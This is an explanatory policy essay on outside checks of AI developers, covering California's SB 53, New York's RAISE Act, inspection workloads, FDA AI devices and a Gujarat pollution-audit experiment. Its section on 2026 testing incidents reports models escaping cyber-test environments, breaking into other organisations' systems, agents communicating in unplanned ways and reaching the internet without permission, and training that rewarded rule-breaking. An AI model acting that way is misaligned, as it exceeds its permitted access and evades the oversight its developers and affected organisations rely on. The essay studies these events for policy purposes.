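# How AI Firms Can Be Checked by Outsiders Without Governments Policing Every AI Application

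## Why developers check themselves and why governments cannot check every use

Companies that train AI models do most of the safety testing themselves. They choose the tests, run them, read the results and decide whether to release the model, and usually nobody outside the company has to agree. People in AI policy call this "marking their own homework". One model can be used in thousands of products, and no government has the staff to inspect them all. Lawmakers who dislike the arrangement have therefore looked for ways to put an outside assessor at a few points in the chain from model to product and to limit the state to supervising those points.

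Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did much to popularise the phrase in AI. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, he said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. He said they had reasons to race one another, and that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". His remedy was a government testing body, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI), but he also decided "not to rush to regulate". A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced that like-minded governments and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release.

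The Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, published one expert's objection that Sunak did not trust AI companies to check themselves, yet seemed content to let them continue. The objection had merit because the agreement depended on the companies' cooperation, and Sunak proposed no law that would let the government block a model's release.

### The conflict of interest

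*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes between developing a test, conducting it and interpreting the result. A company that does any of these for its own model has a conflict of interest. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. Its staff may write a test that is easy to pass. They also decide how hard to try to bring out the model's full ability, and too little effort makes a capable model look harmless. Then they decide whether a borderline score counts as a warning. These choices can favour release without anyone lying, because release brings in revenue and a delay helps competitors.

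The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, thinks this happens in practice. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. The group also complains that the companies write the standards they measure themselves against. This is an advocacy group's reading of company documents, which the companies may read differently. But the second complaint hardly depends on the first, because a developer that writes its own rules can keep all of them and still take large risks.

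Supporters of outside checks often point to other industries. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) observed that Boeing would not be the only judge of whether a plane with a structural problem could fly, that drug companies do not get the final say on their own trial results, and that public companies do not sign off their own accounts. Drug companies do, however, conduct their own clinical trials, under a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets, as Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. They give up the final verdict and some control over the design of the test.

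That division of labor matters for AI because most of the people and machines that could do the testing are in industry. Hatheway puts the private share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80 percent and reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to private employers. Self-assessment also has merits. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey of assessment methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, points out that a company's privileged access to its own systems allows thorough testing and leaves a paper trail for later scrutiny. The dispute is over who else gets to test and whose judgment counts, since few people want developers to stop testing.

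### What gets assessed, and by whom

A *model* is the trained program, such as a language model that continues text. A *system* is the model together with the software around it, such as the interface, the filters and the tools it can operate. An *application* is a particular use of a system, such as screening job applicants or summarizing medical records. One family of systems can have many applications. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 102 of the uses on the US government's list of its own AI uses ran on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. An assessor who had examined Copilot once would not have seen how it was used in any of those 102 settings.

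Assessments also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment (self-assessment), the company that built the system examines it. In a second-party assessment, a customer does so, as when a bank tries out a vendor's software before buying. A third-party assessment comes from a body that neither built the system nor uses it, but that body is not necessarily fully independent. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and asks whether the company controls which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask, and what becomes public. Thurnherr and colleagues add that evaluators who need repeat business from AI companies have a reason to keep them happy.

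People also use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" almost interchangeably, which hides a difference in what the assessor is asked to find out.

An *evaluation* measures what a model or system does. The virus test above, for example, measures how much help the model gives.

A *compliance audit* checks whether a company did what a rule, or its own policy, requires. For example, Illinois's SB 315, a July 2026 law, requires leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and then undergo audits of compliance "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The independent audits start on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

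An *adequacy assessment* judges whether the measures are good enough. If a framework requires ten hours of testing for virus-making ability, a compliance auditor confirms that the ten hours were done, while an adequacy assessor asks whether ten hours could have revealed the danger. The Midas Project made an informal adequacy judgment when it called the companies' standards "largely inadequate". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors of the most capable models do more than check compliance. They would have access to non-public information, verify developers' safety claims, and evaluate the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards.

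### Why inspecting every application is impractical

The state checks some medicines and machines itself rather than leaving this to their makers, but it cannot do the same for every use of AI. The first obstacle is the number of uses. GovExec counts 3,611 across 56 US federal bodies in 2025, up 105 percent in a year, a total that excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Private use is far larger. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 19.8 percent in early May 2026, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Data* (2025) gives about 5.9 million firms with employees in 2023. Multiplying the two suggests that roughly 1.17 million firms use AI.

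Many firms that adopt AI have more than one use for it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the same business survey, found that 57 percent of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions, such as sales or finance. Even if each of those firms had only one use and each of the rest had only four, the average would be about 2.3 (0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × 4).

A short calculation turns these figures into a payroll. It is illustrative only. Let an inspector work 220 days a year and spend five days on each application, which is quick for anything that affects people's jobs or health. Then

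inspectors needed = applications × checks per year × 5 ÷ 220.

| What the inspectors check | Applications | Checks per year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported uses in federal agencies | 3,611 | 1 | 82 |
| One use per AI-using firm | 1.17 million | 1 | about 27,000 |
| 2.3 uses per AI-using firm | 2.7 million | 1 | about 61,000 |
| The same uses, rechecked each quarter | 2.7 million | 4 | about 243,000 |

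This estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten, because the firm count is older than the usage rate, a business function is not quite the same as an application, and many of these uses are too trivial for anyone to inspect. But under any plausible assumptions, the workload grows with the number of AI users, while the number of companies that train the most capable models stays small.

The second difficulty, illustrated by the last row of the table, is that software changes after approval. A developer may replace the model in a product while the deployer (the organization using the product) changes nothing else. An inspection of the old version then provides little evidence about the new one.

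The risk of an AI product often depends on how it is used, so approving it once for everyone is not enough. The same software may summarize meeting minutes and patient records, but only a mistake in summarizing a patient's record can lead to the wrong treatment. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" among its high-impact uses for this sort of reason.

Regulators also know much less than the companies do. Federal agencies must report their AI uses to the Office of Management and Budget. For private firms, the Census Bureau relies on a survey that shows how many businesses use AI in finance or personnel, but not which software made which decision. The gap is even wider for the models themselves, and Sunak gave it as a reason for delaying legislation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that people did not yet fully understand.

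### Medical devices, which the state does check one by one

The FDA has authorized AI medical devices individually since 1995. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 on the agency's list as of September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before, though the FDA has cautioned that the list is not exhaustive. Product-by-product review is therefore possible, but it may depend on conditions that don't hold elsewhere.

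One condition for governments to check every AI use is that there are few enough to review. The FDA authorized 335 AI devices in 2025, the most in any full year so far. Federal agencies added more than 1,800 AI uses to their inventory over roughly the same period.

Another is light review. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. According to Mesko, this route needs no new clinical trials. Only 21 devices went through premarket approval, the strict route for high-risk products, which requires clinical evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the agency had cleared by December 5, 2025. Lunde linked 34 of them to a registered prospective trial and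 found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Some devices, such as software that tidies up an image, probably do not need a trial of that kind, and a search like this misses unpublished work. Still, three in 1,357 is very few, which suggests that a government can clear every product even when there is little evidence about whether the products help anyone.

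The third condition is a narrow task. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices, and when software looks for one thing in one kind of scan, a reviewer can compare its output with a right answer. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found few devices in many other specialties, including some that make up much of American medical practice. According to Mesko, no authorized device uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images and underlies chatbots. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The general-purpose assistants that have spread through offices have no single task to test.

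Even here, the government does not have to do all the reviewing itself. Some of the image-management software on the list qualifies for the agency's third-party review program, as AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* notes, so an outside organization can carry out the initial review.

### The case for relying on existing law

Some people would say that governments shouldn't try to check every use of AI in the first place. Society does not pre-approve most uses of spreadsheets or telephones, but punishes fraud, discrimination and negligence, whatever tool the offender used. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that generally applicable laws, which target particular harms rather than particular technologies, already let the American legal system adapt to AI. *No new acronyms required*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, traces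 this idea to Judge Frank Easterbrook's "Law of the Horse", a warning against inventing a separate body of law for each new technology. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) likewise urged that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should leave AI applications to existing regulators and industry-led standards. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that state attorneys general are applying privacy and consumer protection laws to AI incidents.

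This reply seems right for most applications. A shop that drafts its advertisements with AI doesn't need an inspector, and a lender that discriminates breaks the same law whether or not it uses a model. If most of the 1.17 million firms above resemble the shop, the shortage of 27,000 inspectors matters little.

Courts are a weaker check in other situations because they usually act after the damage is done and need someone who can show what caused it. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision, let alone how the developer tested it. Old legal doctrines can also fit AI badly. The law firm commentary *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* (McGuireWoods, 2026) raises the problem of applying existing law to questions it wasn't designed to answer. It cites a New York federal court that had to work out, without guidance from legislators, how attorney-client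 privilege applies to AI.

The largest gap in oversight is for the models themselves, which often belong to no sector and so have no sector regulator. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, defines "critical safety incidents" to include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its own developer to subvert monitoring. A banking supervisor or medical regulator would have no particular reason to look for any of these before they happened. If one led to a mass-casualty attack, damages awarded afterwards would do little to make up for the harm, and the company might not be able to pay them. In Australia, InnovationAus reported on a study that surveyed dozens of experts and judged the country's existing regulations "inadequate" for the emerging risks of general-purpose models. This is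 weak evidence on its own, because specialists in a risk tend to be concerned about it, but it also suggests a gap in regulation.

### Ways to narrow the state's task, and five questions about each

Most proposals would reduce the number of developers or uses the state must check, because it cannot check them all. A law can set a *threshold*, often training compute above 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such a law would cover a handful of developers and none of their customers, but it would miss harm from smaller models. A law can also sort uses into *risk tiers*, as the EU's AI Act does, and reserve scrutiny for the upper ones. US agencies classed 445 of their 3,611 AI uses, about 12 percent, as high-impact. If the same share held among private firms (nobody knows whether it does), the number of inspectors needed would fall from the table's 27,000 to about 3,300.

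*Sampling* cuts the number further. Inspecting one in twenty of those high-impact uses each year would take about 160 people. But sampling deters companies only if the penalties are large enough. If a company saves *g* by skipping a precaution, and inspectors catch it with probability *p*, a fine *F* deters it only when *p* × *F* exceeds *g*. If inspectors check one use in twenty, the fine has to be more than twenty times the saving, and higher still if they sometimes miss the fault.

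*Delegation* moves the same amount of work to private assessors, whom the state licenses and oversees. American bills call such an assessor an independent verification organization (IVO). LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions, including a Connecticut pilot that may approve up to five IVOs. A state can easily oversee five assessors, but as the title implies, they can have the same conflict of interest as developers if developers hire them. *Liability* replaces routine inspection by making companies pay for the harm they cause, in the hope that they or their insurers will do the checking. It has the weaknesses of the courts described above.

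Laws often combine these devices, and two that look alike on paper can work very differently. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Who chooses the assessor? A company that can pick among assessors can pick a lenient one.
2. Who pays? An assessor who lives on fees from the companies it examines has something to lose by reporting bad news, even if somebody else made the appointment.
3. Against what standard? The assessor may apply a legal rule, a technical norm or the company's own promises, and with the last of these a company does better by promising less.
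4. With what access? Hatheway notes that outside groups without a relationship to an AI company often cannot get full access to its models and training data, and an assessor who sees only the public product can say little about the tests behind it.
5. What follows a bad result? The answer could be a delayed release, a fine, a lost certificate, publication or nothing at all. Hatheway's complaint about the White House's plan to vet models was of this kind: officials might review a model and still have no power to block it.

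## California's SB 53: developers assess themselves and publish the results

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets developers keep testing their own models but requires the largest to publish how they test and what they find. It has been in force since January 2026. It is a useful baseline because stricter laws tend to keep its disclosure duties and add an outside assessor, as Illinois did with its audits.

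Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), promised "commonsense guardrails" that would still leave room for innovation. The bill drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which an expert group recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The group called third-party risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), but the legislature left them optional and made only disclosure compulsory.

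### Which companies and which risks

*SB 53*, a page on the legislative tracker GovBuddy, reproduces the enacted text. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A *large* frontier developor is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to this group. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that it might then need another law.

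SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A hiring tool that turned away thousands of qualified people would not meet this definition. SB 53 puts no duties on the bank or hospital that uses a model, so California does not have to inspect every application.

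### What developers must publish

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as potentially catastrophic, the precautions it takes when a model crosses one, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. This means a developer can loosen a commitment up to 30 days before explaining why.

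Developers largely decide what goes into their frameworks. In an analysis of the bill, California Assembly staff noted that it set no specific standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Two developers could both comply even if one set its biological threshold at a model that gives a novice some measurable help and the other set it at a model that can guide a novice through the whole process.

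A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model it releases. Smaller frontier developers have to include little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Developers can publish the report on the day of release, so nobody outside the company needs to have read it before the public gets the model.

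Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to somebody else, so it doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office receives these summaries in confidence through a portal on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center page.

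### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gets at, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and death or injury results;
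- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. A developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary containing only anonymized and aggregated information.

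The state has no inspectors inside these companies, so the law relies heavily on employees to report problems. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. This protection does not extend to telling journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

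Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A large developer violates the law if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company at the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty is less than a day's revenue. If such a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000, probably less than it would gain by releasing a model some weeks earlier. Bad publicity might deter it more than the fine.

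### A duty to disclose outside assessors, but not to use them

SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they use third-party assessors but does not require them to hire any. The framework must describe the developer's approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its precautions. The transparency report must summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could apparently say so in both documents and still comply. In an analysis of a later bill, SB 813, California Assembly staff confirmed that the state had considered several independent audit requirements for AI and enacted none.

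Under SB 53, outside assessment becomes compulsory only if a developer promises it in its framework. The developer can then be penalized for breaking that promise. This makes voluntary commitments more serious than they were before 2026, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to write fewer of them.

The developer decides whether an outsider assesses its model, picks and pays the assessor, writes the standard and decides how much the assessor may see. A bad result blocks a release only if the developer's own framework provides for that. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the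 bill "does a little, not enough".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York has adopted much the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. That version brought the state "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

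The best-known difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, also notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. That could matter more than the deadline, because New York can then fill in details that California leaves to the companies. The office will share enforcement with the attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must file a statement of who they are and who owns them, and will pay a levy to cover the department's costs of administering these filings. The levy makes the industry fund its supervisor, but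 companies don't get to choose who supervises them.

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped them, along with whistleblower protections and some of the original fines. The RAISE Act therefore gives whistleblowers less protection than SB 53 does.

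### The case for trusting developers first

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the California approach as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that turn out to be useless, but waiting for proof may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Public bodies then verify the developers' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

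Starting this way has considerable advantages. Besides having the privileged access that Bogen counts in favor of self-assessment, developers can work faster. Their staff can run a new test the same afternoon, while an outside body would first have to negotiate access and set up its equipment. Secrecy can also be legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would help somebody make one, and each outside party with deep access gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. John Bailey makes a related point about legislation in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, so lawmakers do well to begin by requiring disclosure.

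The "verify" half is weak in SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries, and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives neither the power to test a model or inspect a company's records. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which in practice means having enough capable people outside the companies to check their claims. They also want the government to get enough information about serious incidents. Finally, they want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, because capabilities might then grow much too fast for yearly framework reviews to keep up.

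Some basic choices are also still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. The state is collecting public comments on coverage through the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and the department must send the legislature its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. The Carnegie report is partly an insiders' account, because people who worked on it or advised its authors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

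### The testing incidents of 2026

Self-reporting had its first real trial within seven months. In July and August 2026, several developers disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into other organizations' computers. Developers run such tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off to reveal a model's full ability. The test environment is normally cut off from the internet, but in these cases the isolation failed.

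OpenAI came first, saying on July 21 that its models had caused a breach that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had reported the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The models had got out of their test environment while trying to solve the tests. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, describes how the company learned that it was responsible. It found out only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

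*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes the technical report that OpenAI released on August 26. About two months before the July announcement, an OpenAI team had seen its AI agents passing messages to one another in an unplanned way and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, and the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also reported that its training had sometimes rewarded models for this kind of rule-breaking, which would have been very hard for an outsider to discover. The company paused some of its work on new models and delayed a release. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, and others asked it to preserve documents.

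OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own records. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the review began on July 23. A week later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organizations. The company and its testing contractor had misunderstood each other, and the tests had been connected to the internet by mistake. *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

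A fourth case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed a set of records from tests with internet access, one of which contained an intrusion from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records, using its model Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This provides some reassurance about those records, although a Claude model was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models.

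Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing. On August 4, UK AISI, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during tests run by AISI, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

| Incident | Who noticed | When the public learned | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Breach: mid-July; OpenAI's role: July 21 | OpenAI; Alabama's attorney general |
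| Claude models enter three organizations | Anthropic, in a later review | July 30, months after the events | Anthropic, with an outside review planned |
| Claude model enters a fourth organization | Anthropic, in August | September 9, about eight months after the event | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without authorization in a UK AISI test | UK AISI | August 4 | UK AISI reported it; Anthropic planned its own analysis |

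### What disclosure did and did not achieve

The companies did come forward, and some of the details they disclosed were unflattering to them. Anthropic reported that two organizations had noticed nothing, which it could probably have kept quiet. This suggests that self-reporting has some value.

SB 53 probably deserves little of the credit. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries and nothing like $1 billion in damage, so the incidents would count under the law only if a model had deceived its developer. It is debatable whether OpenAI's agents did so by getting around the company's controls. The case is weaker for Anthropic's models, which had been told they were in a simulation and reached the internet through a human mistake. The law's transparency reports would not have helped much either, because the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was only for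 OpenAI's internal use and did not require one. If the companies had filed incident reports, the public would have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymized summary, with far less information than the companies published voluntarily.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support compulsory outside verification, argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". This fits Anthropic's case well but is a little too strong for OpenAI's, since Hugging Face had already reported the breach without identifying who was responsible. Freedman and Hadfield also write that Anthropic's models stole data in one case, while Anthropic, as Xinhua reports, found no evidence that anyone's sensitive information had been stolen or exposed. Both may be true if the data were not sensitive, but outsiders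 had to take the company's word for that too.

The disclosed incidents are therefore a minimum, and outsiders cannot tell how many more there were. A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked safer than Anthropic. Deadlines do not solve this, because a developer cannot report an event it has not noticed, even with a 72-hour limit. California's 15 days run from discovery, so they would have started in August for the January intrusion.

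The prospect of outside review did help in that case. Anthropic had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to review the incidents, and found the missing records while assembling material for it.

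## The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment: who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic chose its own reviewer, METR, and SB 53 lets every developer do the same. A company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). When factories hired their own auditors, the auditors often reported illegal pollution as legal. The same audit firms reported far more honestly at factories where somebody else assigned them, paid them and rechecked their work.

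### How factories bought their audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of public policies, including this one.) The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversaw about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all. Private auditors were supposed to fill the gap, much as they would in the AI proposals.

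Each plant hired an audit firm and agreed a price with it. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the board. The scheme had respectable safeguards on paper, since the board certified the teams and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

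An honest audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said that reports sold for 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples. The board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. The board barely read the reports, and industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because the board did nothing with them.

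### The design

The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire private audit firms. The researchers chose 233 of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
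- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings, unannounced, at the same spots and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not where it would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took, for each pollutant,

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings,

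and averaged the results into one score per auditor. A score of zero meant that the two sets of readings agreed on average. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants from both groups.

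### What the auditors reported and what the plants emitted

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. The back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, between three quarters of it and the full amount, when only 19 percent belonged there. They presumably did this because a plant that narrowly passes attracts little attention.

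The table covers all the pollutants together. Its figures for the new rules follow from the regression estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants under the new rules, so the result can't be explained by better auditors being keener to join the scheme. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had an incentive to.

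Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the reformed group than in the other group. That is a 28 percent cut, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network the experiment's researchers belong to. This result is less solid than the one about honesty. The fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped, though the researchers give decent reasons for thinking those readings are genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

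Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest report was likely to bring severe penalties only for them. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

### Which of the four changes did the work?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the changes, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The researchers thought the sample was too small to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor paid a higher fee can keep the money and go on inventing readings if nobody checks them. Back-checks do little if the plant still chooses its auditor, because a reputation for leniency attracts customers. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover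 the cost of sampling.

There are hints in the data that the accuracy bonus and the back-checks both helped. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, though something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at other plants under those rules. The higher fee cannot have made auditors honest by itself, because it averaged only 21,000 rupees more than the old price, while doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more.

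In 2015 Gujarat adopted part of the package, providing a rough test of random assignment and fixed fees without on-site back-checks. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and the plants pay the fees. 3ie found the back-checks still missing in 2019. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined the audit reports of 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's resulting 2022 report, records that the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. It also notes that the public could not see the audit reports and that the state had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018.

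This is weak evidence that assignment and fees are not enough without back-checks. The chapter does not give the size of the mismatches, and emissions vary from day to day. The units also included refineries and power stations, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants.

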